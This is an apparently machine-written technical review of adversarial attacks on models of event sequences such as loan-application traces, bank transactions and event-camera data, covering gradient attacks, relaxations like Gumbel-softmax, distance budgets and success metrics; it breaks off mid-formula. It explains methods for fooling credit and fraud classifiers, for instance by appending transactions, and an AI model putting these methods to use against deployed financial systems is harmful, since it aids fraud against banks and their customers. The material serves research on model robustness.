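# Adversarial attacks on event sequences and the differentiable surrogates used to find them

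## Event sequences and why ordinary gradient attacks fail on them

An event sequence is an ordered list of discrete events, usually with the time of each one. Examples include card payments, the steps of a loan application, the entries in a hospital record and the signals of an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen. Machine-learning models trained on these sequences predict what will happen next or sort cases into classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer.

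Most of the standard attacks come from work on images. They use the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input to decide how to change each pixel slightly. Events can't be changed slightly in this way, because there is no intermediate step between a drug store purchase and a cash withdrawal. Many attackers therefore replace the discrete choices with smooth functions, called differentiable surrogates, follow gradients through those functions, and convert the result back into real events.

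### A loan application as a trace

In a small example from *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* (Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024), Tom applies for a loan of 250,000. The bank's system records four steps before the bank rejects him.

| Event | Activity | Time | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter Loan Application | 23:00 | R5 |
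| 2 | Initial Review | 23:25 | R2 |
| 3 | Document Verification | 23:35 | R2 |
| 4 | Credit Check | 23:56 | R2 |

Each row is an event. The activity is the event's mark, or type, which comes from a finite set. The time is its timestamp, and the resource (whoever or whatever carried out the step) is a further attribute. The ordered events of one case form a trace, and a collection of traces is an event log. A prefix is the first part of a trace. A model uses it to predict what comes later, which in this example is whether the bank will grant the loan.

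In the same log, Sarah applies for 390,000 at 23:00 and has her Initial Review at 23:10. The bank accepts her. Her two events have the same marks in the same order as Tom's first two, so a model that receives only the marks cannot tell the two prefixes apart. A model can distinguish them only by the times, the resources or the loan amounts.

Bank transactions have the same structure but a larger vocabulary. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), an event consists of a merchant category code (such as drug store, cash machine or grocery), an amount and a timestamp. The four datasets have between 187 and 409 codes, and their average number of transactions per client ranges from 42 to 268.

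### From events to numbers

A neural network takes numbers as input, so each mark needs a numerical form. The simplest is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one at the mark's position. If the four loan activities are ordered as in the table, Initial Review is (0, 1, 0, 0). One-hot vectors grow long when there are many marks, and they put every mark at the same distance from every other. Most networks therefore use an embedding, a table with one row of learned numbers for each mark, so marks with similar roles can have similar rows. To represent time, earlier models used the gap since the previous event or its logarithm, and later ones apply sine and cosine functions to the timestamp (Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues, 2021, *Neural Temporal Point Processes*).

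The model then has to combine the events. One option is to count how often each mark occurs, which discards the order, so reordering a trace does nothing to a model that works from counts alone. A recurrent network keeps the order. It holds a list of numbers, its hidden state h, and revises it after each event:

hᵢ₊₁ = Update(hᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the numerical form of event i. An attention model, such as a transformer, computes a summary at each position directly from all the events up to that point, with learned weights. The recurrent computation takes time proportional to the number of events and the attention computation usually takes time proportional to its square, though attention can treat all positions in parallel.

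### Marked temporal point processes

Some target models put a trace into a class. Others predict which event comes next and when, and the usual tool for that is a marked temporal point process, a probability distribution over sequences of marked events in continuous time. It has two parts. The intensity λ(t | H(t)) is the expected number of events per unit of time at moment t, given the history H(t), that is, all events before t. The mark distribution m(c | H(t)) is the probability that an event at that moment has mark c. For a sequence with marks c₁ to c_N at times t₁ to t_N, observed from time 0 to time T, the log-likelihood is

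log p = Σᵢ [ log λ(tᵢ | H(tᵢ)) + log m(cᵢ | H(tᵢ)) ] − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t | H(t)) dt

The sum is larger when the model assigns high intensity to the times when events occurred and high probability to their marks. Subtracting the integral of the intensity over the whole period accounts for the times when no event occurred.

Tom's trace has three events in the 56 minutes from just after 23:00 to 23:56. If the intensity is a constant λ per minute and all four marks are equally likely, the log-likelihood is 3 log λ − 56λ + 3 log ¼. It is highest at λ = 3/56, or about one event every 19 minutes. A larger λ would make the three events more probable, but it would reduce the probability of the quiet minutes by a larger factor.

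Real models let the intensity depend on the past. In a Hawkes process, the intensity is a base rate plus a contribution from each earlier event, which depends on how long ago that event happened (Zhou, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in Temporal Point Processes*). Neural versions replace the sum with a recurrent or attention network. Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle (2026) found in *Flexible Intensities Matter* that most of the wide lead benchmarks had reported for neural versions disappears once the Hawkes process has flexible base rates and response curves. Among their seven datasets, neural models predicted the type of the next event better only on intensive-care records. Hawkes processes are therefore realistic targets too, and they react differently from neural models to some attacks.

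An attack on a point process can lower the likelihood the model assigns to events instead of flipping a class label. *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for an altered history under which the model gives a low likelihood to the events that actually followed.

### Gradient attacks on continuous inputs

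The simplest gradient attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example, in their sense, is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that leads the model to a confident wrong answer. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one slope for each input number. FGSM keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every input number by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

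The step works because tiny changes add up. If a model multiplies n input numbers by weights of average size m and adds the results, FGSM shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no single number changes by more than ε. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has about 150,000 numbers, while Tom's four one-hot vectors have sixteen, so an attack on short traces has to rely on a few large changes.

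Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each round of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step of size α and then applies Π, which moves the result to the nearest point within the budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and finding that the final losses clustered tightly. From this, the paper conjectures that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The evidence is limited to small images and a budget that restricts the change to each pixel, and it does not extend to discrete inputs.

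Both methods assume that the allowed inputs fill the space around the original and that the loss varies smoothly there. Strictly speaking, digital images also break the first assumption, because a pixel in an ordinary file has only 256 levels. Unlike marks, however, these levels have an order, and they lie close together. In the best-known example of Goodfellow and colleagues, ε was 0.007, about one level, so rounding the result to a real image changes it little.

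### A small step from one event reaches no other event

If the event is Initial Review, (0, 1, 0, 0), and the slopes are positive for Document Verification and Credit Check and negative for the other two activities, FGSM with ε = 0.1 gives (−0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). No event has that vector, and rounding to the nearest real event returns Initial Review, so the attack changes nothing. The same happens for every ε below one half. Just above one half, rounding no longer returns Initial Review, but Document Verification and Credit Check are exactly tied because FGSM ignores the sizes of the slopes. PGD with small steps also fails if it rounds after each one, because the rounding undoes every step.

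The attacker could keep the sizes of the slopes and use the slopes to rank possible replacement events. This often helps, but the ranking is still a guess, because a slope describes the loss near the original input and a different event is far from it.

Embeddings do not remove the problem. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network turned each word into 128 continuous numbers, but the dictionary held only about 10,000 words, so nearly every point in that space corresponded to no word at all. The attack therefore searched the dictionary for the word whose embedding lay closest to the direction the gradient indicated. It made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews, which came from the network's own training data, by changing an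 average of about 9 words in a review of 71. One altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which is ungrammatical and which few readers would take for praise.

An attacker can try every alternative only in the smallest attacks. For a bank client with 86 transactions and 187 possible codes, the averages in one of the datasets of Fursov and colleagues, there are 15,996 ways to replace the code of one transaction, and a computer can test them all. Two replacements allow about 126 million combinations. Gradients become useful at that point, so attackers use relaxation, which enlarges the discrete set of marks to a continuous one that contains mixtures of them.

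### A small delay can swap two events

Timestamps are continuous, so gradient attacks work on them unchanged as long as the order of events stays the same. Tom's Initial Review took place at 23:25 and his Document Verification at 23:35. Delaying the review by nine minutes and 59 seconds keeps it second, but delaying it by two more seconds makes it third. The model then processes Document Verification second, and the one-hot vector in that position jumps from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0).

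Chakraborty and colleagues identify this jump as the central technical difficulty in attacking point processes. The model's summary of the first two events changes abruptly because it now summarises a different pair. The gradient measures only the effect of moving an event within its current place in the order, so it contains no information about what happens once the event passes a neighbour. Sorting causes the problem because it turns times into whole-number positions. These positions stay constant while the times vary a little and then change all at once when one event passes another, so their slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the crossing.

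The effect of the swap depends on the model. In a Hawkes process, the intensity is a sum over past events, and the order of the terms does not matter. If the response curves are continuous, moving the review to a few seconds after the verification barely changes the intensity at 23:56. The likelihood of the two swapped events can still jump, because each now has a different history. A recurrent network updates its hidden state one event at a time, so swapping two events generally changes the hidden state for the rest of the trace.

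Trying every order to find the best one is again impractical for all but short traces. Tom's four events have 24 possible orders, but a sequence of 37 events, the average length in the taxi-trip data that Mehrtens and colleagues use, has more than 10⁴³.

### What the attacker knows and changes

The terms for describing attackers are fairly settled, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) has set them out. A poisoning attack corrupts training, for instance by planting false records in the training data. An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. The attacks on event sequences described so far are all evasion attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including the parameters needed to compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit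 inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

A black-box attacker can still use gradients by computing them on a substitute model, which the attacker trains or already holds. Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They sent artificial images to MetaMind's online classifier, trained their own network on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on that network. The online classifier got 84% of these wrong. But they made the artificial images by shifting existing ones along the sign of a gradient, a step that meets the same obstacle when the inputs are events. Fursov and colleagues avoided the queries by training the target on 65% of each dataset and the substitute on the remaining 35%. This is generous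 to the attacker, who would need thousands of genuine customer histories from the same source.

What remains is the kind of change. There are four, and Tom's trace can illustrate each.

| Alteration | Example on Tom's trace |
|---|---|
| Replace | Document Verification at 23:35 becomes a second Initial Review |
| Insert or delete | A second Credit Check appears at 23:59, or Document Verification disappears |
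| Reorder | Document Verification happens at 23:25 and Initial Review at 23:35 |
| Retime | Initial Review moves from 23:25 to 23:33 and stays second |

Which of these changes an attacker can make depends on the setting. A bank client can make a new purchase but cannot rewrite last month's, so Fursov and colleagues pay special attention to adding transactions at the end of a history. Reordering can produce traces that the bank's own procedures forbid. Stevens and colleagues warn, for example, that a Credit Check before Document Verification may be unrealistic. Chakraborty and colleagues combine reordering with noise on the timestamps. On event-camera data, *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) lets the attacker change only the timing of signals, not their number or size. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) shows that a timing shift can mislead a model with fine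 time resolution while leaving a coarser detector's input unchanged, so that the detector cannot notice it.

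## Measuring the size and the effect of a change

A budget limits how much an attacker may change the input, so it requires a way to measure change. This is simple for images, because the original and altered versions have the same pixel positions and subtracting one from the other gives the difference at each pixel. Two event sequences can differ in length, order, marks and times, and the measures in use often rank the same two changes differently by size. To measure the harm an attack does, some studies count changed predictions and others count wrong ones.

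### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) defines it recursively. If both sequences start with the same entry, the distance equals the distance between what remains after removing that entry from each. If they start differently, the distance is one plus the smallest of the distances that remain after removing the first entry from the original (a deletion), from the altered sequence (an insertion) or from both (a replacement). If one sequence is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

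Tom's loan application has four activities, abbreviated E, I, D and C. If Initial Review (I) and Document Verification (D) swap places, E I D C becomes E D I C. Both sequences start with E, so the first difference is at the second entry. Inserting, deleting or substituting an activity there leaves the remaining sequences one edit apart, so the Levenshtein distance is two. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which Stevens and colleagues use for business processes, also allows exchanging two neighbours, so it counts the swap as one edit.

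An attacker or tester can use edit distance as a budget by setting a maximum number of edits, k. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) defines a text classifier as robust on an input if the correct class gets the highest score for every sequence within k edits of that input. With only four possible activities, 32 other sequences are within one edit of Tom's trace, or 35 if swapping neighbours counts as one edit.

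A single edit matters more in a short sequence than in a long one. *Sharing FANCI Features* (2021), a study of tools that detect computer-generated domain names, therefore divides the Damerau–Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer sequence. One replacement then scores 0.25 in Tom's trace and 0.004 in a history of 268 transactions. The divided distance can violate the triangle inequality, although the paper states that the division preserves all the properties of a distance. Turning A B C into C A B takes two edits, which is 2/3 after division, but going through C A B C gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Adding up the normalised distances of successive changes can therefore understate how far the result is from the original.

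The transaction studies call their edit count the word error rate. The term comes from speech recognition, where it means the number of edits divided by the number of words in the reference text. In the 2021 study of bank clients by Fursov and colleagues, it is the plain number of edits, so a value of 2 means two changed or added transactions. An earlier paper from the same group, *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020), uses both the plain count and the count divided by the length of the longer sequence.

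*Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every attack makes at least one edit, but its own results contradict this. On transactions labelled by the client's age, an FGSM attack makes an average of 0.33 edits per sequence. Since the number of edits to a sequence is always a whole number, the attack must have left at least two thirds of the sequences unchanged.

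### Comparing positions and comparing totals

L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the one-hot vectors, and L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Replacing one event turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one, which gives an L1 distance of 2 and an L2 distance of √2, or 1.41. For k replacements, the distances are 2k and √(2k). Stevens and colleagues report matching values of 2.00 and 1.41 for attacks that replace one event, and 6.00 and 2.45 for attacks that replace three.

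Earth mover's distance compares totals instead. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Applying it to marks requires choosing a distance between them. The table below uses each mark's share of the trace and sets the distance between any two different marks to 1. For L1 and L2, the original is padded with a row of zeros where the altered trace is longer.

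| Change to Tom's trace | Result | Edit distance | Damerau–Levenshtein | L1 | L2 | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document Verification becomes a second Initial Review | E I I C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Initial Review and Document Verification swap | E D I C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra Credit Check at the end | E I D C C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Extra Credit Check at the start | C E I D C | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
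| Initial Review moves from 23:25 to 23:33 | E I D C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap counts as one edit, two replacements or no change, depending on the column. A distance of zero is right for a model that uses counts of marks, like several of the targets of Stevens and colleagues, but not for a recurrent network. The extra Credit Check counts as one edit wherever it is inserted, but inserting it at the start shifts every later event and raises the L1 distance from 1 to 9. L1 and L2 suit attacks that only replace events and are misleading for attacks that insert or delete them.

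Earth mover's distance is hard to interpret. On the loan logs, Stevens and colleagues report an average distance of 6.10 for replacing only the last event and 4.20 for an attack that made 29.40 edits on average. Replacing the last event gave 32.26 on building-permit logs and 1.11 on hospital logs. With the costs in the table above, one replacement in a prefix of 31 events, the average length in the loan experiments, would give a distance of about 0.03, so Stevens and colleagues clearly used a different scale. A low value in their results does not mean that an attack changed few events, and values from different logs are not comparable.

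They also sorted their attacks by the two measures, after adjusting for prefix length. Attacks with a high edit distance and a below-median earth mover's distance succeeded up to 60% of the time. Attacks with a high earth mover's distance and at most a moderate edit distance succeeded close to 20% of the time. The first group consists mostly of attacks that replace every event, and the second mostly of attacks that replace one or three. The gap might mean that changes of order do more damage than changes in the mix of events, but the number of replaced events could explain it equally well.

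### Three budgets for timing

None of the measures so far registers a change in timing alone, as the last row of the table shows. *Time Is All It Takes* defines three budgets for attacks that only move events in time. These budgets limit the largest shift of any event, the sum of the shifts, and the number of events that move.

The paper divides every event-camera recording into ten time bins and measures shifts in whole bins. Limiting the largest shift to one bin still lets the attacker move every event in the recording, whereas limiting the number of moved events to 4,000 lets the attacker move each of them from one end of the recording to the other. The strictness of a limit on the number of moved events also depends on the data. In a set of hand-gesture recordings, 4,000 events are 2.45% of the total, while in a set of handwritten digits, 400 events are 14.2%.

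### More noise can mean less distance

The timing budgets require a record of which event moved where. *Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models* (Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2017) uses a distance that needs only the two lists of times. This earth mover's distance pairs the events of the two sequences to make the total time difference as small as possible. The best pairing matches the events in order, earliest with earliest, so sorting both lists is enough to find it. If one sequence has an additional event, the distance grows by the time from that event to the end of the observation period, so inserting an event near the end adds very little.

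Chakraborty and colleagues adapt this distance to sequences of equal length with marks:

Dist(H, H′) = Σᵢ [ |(t′ᵢ − t′₁) − (tᵢ − t₁)| + ρ · 1(c′ᵢ ≠ cᵢ) ]

Here tᵢ and cᵢ are the time and mark of the i-th event in the original sequence, and t′ᵢ and c′ᵢ are those of the i-th event in the altered sequence after sorting by time. The term 1(c′ᵢ ≠ cᵢ) is one if the marks differ and zero otherwise, and ρ sets the weight of a mismatched mark relative to time. Taken literally, the subscript on the altered mark in the published formula would mean that swapping two marks adds nothing to the measured change, but the paper's own example works only if marks are compared position by position, as here. Time in each sequence is measured from its own first event, because most datasets do not record when observation began.

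Take four events at times 1, 3, 4 and 8, all with different marks.

| Change | Largest shift | Total shift | Events moved | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every event | 5 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Add 1.5 to the second event | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 + 2ρ |
| Exchange the times of the second and third events | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2ρ |
| Add 1 to the first event | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adding 5 to every event time changes 1, 3, 4 and 8 to 6, 8, 9 and 13. Counted from the first event, the times are still 0, 2, 3 and 7, and the marks are in the same order, so the distance is zero. Adding 1.5 to only the second event moves it from 3 to 4.5, past its neighbour at 4, so the sorted times become 1, 4, 4.5 and 8. The second and third times are now off by 1 and 0.5, and each of the two wrong marks adds ρ, so the distance is 1.5 + 2ρ. Chakraborty and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that limiting the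 noise does not limit the distance. Their attack therefore fixes the order of events before it adds noise.

Whether shifting every event by the same amount should count as a change depends on the model. The shift has no effect on a model that uses only the gaps between events, but it can affect one that encodes the timestamps themselves, for example by moving purchases from working days to a weekend.

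The last row of the table shows a side effect of aligning the first events. Delaying the first event by 1 brings all three later events closer to it, so the distance is 3, while the same delay to the last event would give a distance of 1. Sequences in the online-shopping data that Chakraborty and colleagues use have an average of 51 events, and at that length, moving the first event by one unit gives a distance of 50.

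The search for an attack uses a variant of the formula that omits the alignment and replaces the count of mismatched marks with a smooth quantity, the probability of a mismatch according to the attacker's model. Under this variant, adding 5 to every event counts as a change of size 20, so the search avoids a change that the original formula measures as zero.

### Changed predictions and wrong predictions

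The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works. Success can mean that the prediction changed or that it is wrong, and these definitions can give different results when the model was wrong before the attack.

| Study | What it counts | On which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | Changed predictions | Those the model first got right |
| *Time Is All It Takes* | Wrong predictions | Those the model first got right |
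| Fursov and colleagues, *Gradient-based adversarial attacks* (2020) | Changed predictions | Those the model first got right |
| Fursov and colleagues, *Differentiable Language Model* (2020) | Changed predictions | All |
| Fursov and colleagues, bank clients (2021) | Changed predictions | All |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Wrong marks and errors in time | All |

The top three rows count the same thing if the model was right at first and the correct answer has stayed the same, because any changed prediction is then wrong. A success rate also means little without its budget, so *Time Is All It Takes* reports the rate at several budgets. For one network on the gesture recordings, it rises from 27.7% with 1,000 moved events to 67.9% with 2,000 and 98.5% with 4,000.

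The 2021 study of bank clients reports adversarial accuracy, where a lower value means a stronger attack. The text describes it as the share of inputs that the target model classifies correctly after the attack, but the formula counts the inputs whose prediction stays the same. The two values can differ widely for a weak model. One target model predicts the age group correctly for 56% of clients, and one attack on it has an adversarial accuracy of 0.49, which by the formula means that 51 of every 100 predictions changed. Since the model was already wrong for about 44 of those 100 clients, the attack may have made anywhere from 7 to 51 correct predictions wrong.

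The study also reports the probability difference, which is the average fall in the model's confidence in its answer. For an FGSM attack on the same model, this difference is only 0.04, although about half the predictions changed. Many of those predictions were probably near the decision boundary before the attack.

### Dividing success by edits

An attack that needs one edit is more impressive than one that needs ten. The normalised accuracy drop gives credit for this by dividing each success by its number of edits and averaging over all N inputs:

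NAD = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(prediction i changed) / editsᵢ

The formula provides a check on how Fursov and colleagues computed adversarial accuracy. The attack with an adversarial accuracy of 0.49 adds exactly two transactions to every history. If that value means 51% of predictions changed, the normalised accuracy drop should be 0.51/2, or about 0.26, which is the figure they report.

An attack that always makes the same number of edits has a maximum score on this measure. For an attack that always appends four transactions, the maximum is 0.25, and one such attack reached it in a white-box test on the age data by changing practically every prediction. Another attack in the same test also changed practically every prediction, but it used an average of 2.51 edits and scored 0.70. This is well above 1/2.51, or 0.40, because the measure calculates a ratio for each client before averaging, and many clients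 needed only one edit while a few needed a lot.

The *Gradient-based adversarial attacks* paper uses the same name for a different formula, so values from the two papers are not comparable. It scores a success as (L − edits)/(L − 1), where L is the length of the longer sequence, and averages only over inputs that the model got right before the attack. For a sequence of ten transactions, a success with five edits scores 0.56 under this formula and 0.20 under the later one. For a sequence of 86 transactions, a success with two edits scores 0.99 and 0.50 respectively. The paper remarks that its measure already puts too much weight on the number of edits, yet the later formula penalises the first few edits much more heavily.

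### Errors in predicted times and marks

For models that predict the next event, Chakraborty and colleagues measure the damage with two averages over the events of a sequence. Mean absolute error is the average gap between an event's predicted and actual times, and mark prediction accuracy is the share of events whose mark the model predicts correctly. Both compare the prediction with the event that happened, not with the model's prediction before the attack. A stronger attack causes higher error and lower accuracy.

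An attack can make a model worse at predicting the next event's mark but better at predicting its time. On the shopping data, a black-box PGD attack cut mark prediction accuracy from 43.70% to 19.20%, but it also reduced the mean absolute error of the time predictions from 0.973 to 0.721.

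## Making discrete choices differentiable

An attacker can use gradients to move from one event to another only if the model accepts inputs between them. Suppose the attacker may keep the third event of Tom's trace, Document Verification, or replace it with Initial Review or Credit Check. A relaxation represents this choice among three marks as numbers that vary smoothly. The attacker must then decide what to feed the model during the search, how to pass the gradient back to those numbers, and how to round the result to a real event.

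### The closest real event

In the attack on film reviews by Papernot and colleagues, the numbers that vary are the coordinates of a word's embedding. The search for the closest real word uses only the signs of the gradient. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives the rule as a formula:

z* = argmin over z of ‖ sign(e(x) − e(z)) − sign(J) ‖

Here e(x) is the embedding of the current event, e(z) is the embedding of a candidate, and J is the gradient of the current class's probability. Because e(z) is subtracted from e(x), a perfect match moves every coordinate in the direction that lowers the probability. The model receives only real events, so the result needs no rounding.

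The rule compares only signs, so it ignores how far each candidate is from the current event. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the current event lies at (0, 0), and the signs of J are (+, −). Candidates at (−0.1, 0.1) and (−3, 2) both match perfectly. The rule ranks them equally, even though the gradient is fairly reliable only for the first, which is much closer. A variant takes a step of a chosen length and picks the event nearest to the end point. Short steps lead back to the original event, and long ones leave the region where the gradient is reliable.

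In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared six attacks on text classifiers and rated only this one "low" on success. But their version changed words at random positions, which accounts for some of the weakness.

### Mixtures of events

A different relaxation lets one position hold several events in different proportions. The one-hot vector becomes a list of shares p₁ to p_K, one for each of the K marks, which are never negative and add up to one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. For three marks it is a triangle with the real events at its corners. A model with an embedding table then receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

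e = Σⱼ pⱼ eⱼ

The slope of the loss with respect to the share of mark j is the dot product of eⱼ and the gradient at that position. One backward pass through the model therefore gives a slope for every mark at every position, even with hundreds of marks. Soft permutations apply the same idea to the order of events.

In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) use this relaxation in an attack called Cat-PGD. They designed it for tables of customer data, but it can be applied to traces by treating each position as a column. The attacker has a financial budget, and each replacement has a price, which is infinite if the replacement is impossible. Suppose replacing Document Verification with Initial Review costs 10, and replacing it with Credit Check costs 40. A mixture of 0.5 Document Verification,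 0.3 Initial Review and 0.2 Credit Check then costs 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.

Cat-PGD alternates between a step along the gradient and a projection back to the allowed mixtures. Suppose a step leads to (0.9, 0.4, −0.1), which adds up to 1.2 and contains a negative share. The nearest point of the simplex is (0.75, 0.25, 0), found by subtracting 0.15 from the first two shares and setting the third to zero. This point may exceed the budget, and correcting that may move it outside the simplex again. Cat-PGD therefore uses Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between projecting onto the simplex and onto the points within budget. It carries forward the correction from each projection, so the result approaches a point that satisfies both constraints.

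The published Cat-PGD algorithm has no rounding step. Kireev and colleagues use it to train robust models, which can learn from mixtures directly. They test the models with a search over actual values, which takes 1 to 10 seconds per example. An attacker who wants a usable sequence has to round the mixture, and rounding can undo the attack.

### The relaxation gap

A toy classifier takes a single event, represented as a share a of Initial Review and a share b = 1 − a of Credit Check. It computes the score 4ab and gives a wrong answer if the score exceeds 0.5. A real event is entirely one or the other, so it scores 0 and does not fool the classifier. An equal mixture scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and does fool it.

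A gradient search that starts at pure Initial Review finds a slope of 4 toward Credit Check, moves that way and stops at the half-and-half mixture, where the score peaks at 1. Rounding the mixture to either real event reduces the score to 0. The relaxation gap is the difference between an attack's effect on the relaxed input and its effect after rounding. Here the gap is 1, which is the attack's entire effect.

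Suppose two classifiers both return 0 for each of two real events, but only one also returns 0 for every mixture of them. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the true objective depends only on a function's values at real one-hot inputs, while relaxed gradients also depend on how the function extends between them. Ordinary training uses only real events, so it does not directly control a neural network's output for an input that is half one event and half another.

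The problem also occurs outside adversarial attacks. In a chemical simulation, a reaction either happens or does not, and molecule counts are whole numbers. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) warns that settings tuned on a relaxed simulation, which allows fractional reactions, may fail in the exact one.

A limit on the number of replacements can widen the gap between a relaxed attack and a discrete one. If the budget allows one replacement, the relaxed attack can spread it across ten positions, giving another event a 10% share at each. Together these small changes may change the model's prediction, but rounding each position to the event with the largest share restores the original sequence.

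The terms for these differences vary. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) studies networks whose units must each be assigned one logic gate. It uses "discretization gap" for the change caused by rounding and "relaxation gap" for the difference between the best relaxed and best discrete solutions.

### Averaging losses instead of events

The toy classifier fails because it receives the average of two events. The attacker can instead treat the shares as probabilities, draw real events according to them, and average the losses. With equal shares, the attacker draws Initial Review half the time and Credit Check half the time, so the expected score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0, which correctly shows that neither event works.

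Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, base their attack, PCAA, on this idea. Each position i has its own distribution πᵢ over the marks, the draws at different positions are independent, and the search looks for the distributions that maximise the expected loss:

max over π of E[ L(f(x′), y) ], where x′ is a sequence drawn from π

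If no budget limits the attack, at least one of the best solutions to this problem is a definite sequence. When the distributions at all positions but one are held fixed, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for each possible event at the remaining position. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so moving all the probability to the event with the highest loss never lowers the expected loss. Repeating this at each position gives a definite sequence at least as good as the original distribution. Bu, Jo and colleagues (2024) prove this for yes-or-no choices in *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization*.

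The guarantee depends on rounding one position at a time. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer only if two particular events both change, and the search assigns each change a probability of 0.45. The expected success is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. Picking the most probable option at each position changes neither event, and the attack fails. Fixing the first change raises the expected success to 0.45, and fixing the second raises it to 1. With a neural network and a long sequence, the attacker can only estimate these expectations from samples, so rounding one position at a time can still fail.

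The guarantee can also fail when a budget limits only the average number of changes. In the same example, suppose the attacker may make one change on average. No sequence with a single change succeeds. If each of the two events changes independently with probability ½, the attack meets this budget and its expected success is ¼. All of that success comes from draws in which both events change, which would exceed a strict limit of one change.

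Xu and colleagues replace the count of changes with a smooth penalty that applies when the sum of −log πᵢ(xᵢ) over all positions exceeds a threshold ζ, where πᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that position i keeps its original event. For normalised probabilities, this sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole sequence stays the same. When each change is unlikely, the sum is close to the average number of changes. If any position is certain to change, the sum is infinite, so the penalty discourages the definite changes that an attacker ultimately needs. In the examples that Xu and colleagues plot, one option still ends up far more probable than the others.

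The attack also needs the gradient of the expected loss, and computing it exactly means evaluating the model on every possible sequence. There are 256 possible sequences for Tom's four events and about 10¹⁹⁵ for a bank client with 86 transactions and 187 codes. Sampling avoids this enumeration but doesn't give a useful gradient. If the probability of an event rises from 0.60 to 0.61, a draw made with the same random numbers usually gives the same event, so the derivative of the result with respect to the probability is zero almost everywhere.

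The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, avoids differentiating through the discrete choice. It multiplies the loss of each sampled sequence by the gradient of that sequence's log-probability and averages the results. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and does not need the model's gradients. But its estimates vary so much from sample to sample that many attackers prefer a smooth approximation of the sampling step.

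### Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an exact way of drawing a random option. For each option, take a number uᵢ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and add it to log πᵢ. The option with the largest sum wins, and option i wins with probability exactly πᵢ. All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on the probabilities. The only remaining obstacle is the step that picks the largest sum, and Jang and colleagues replace it with a smooth function, the softmax:

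yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

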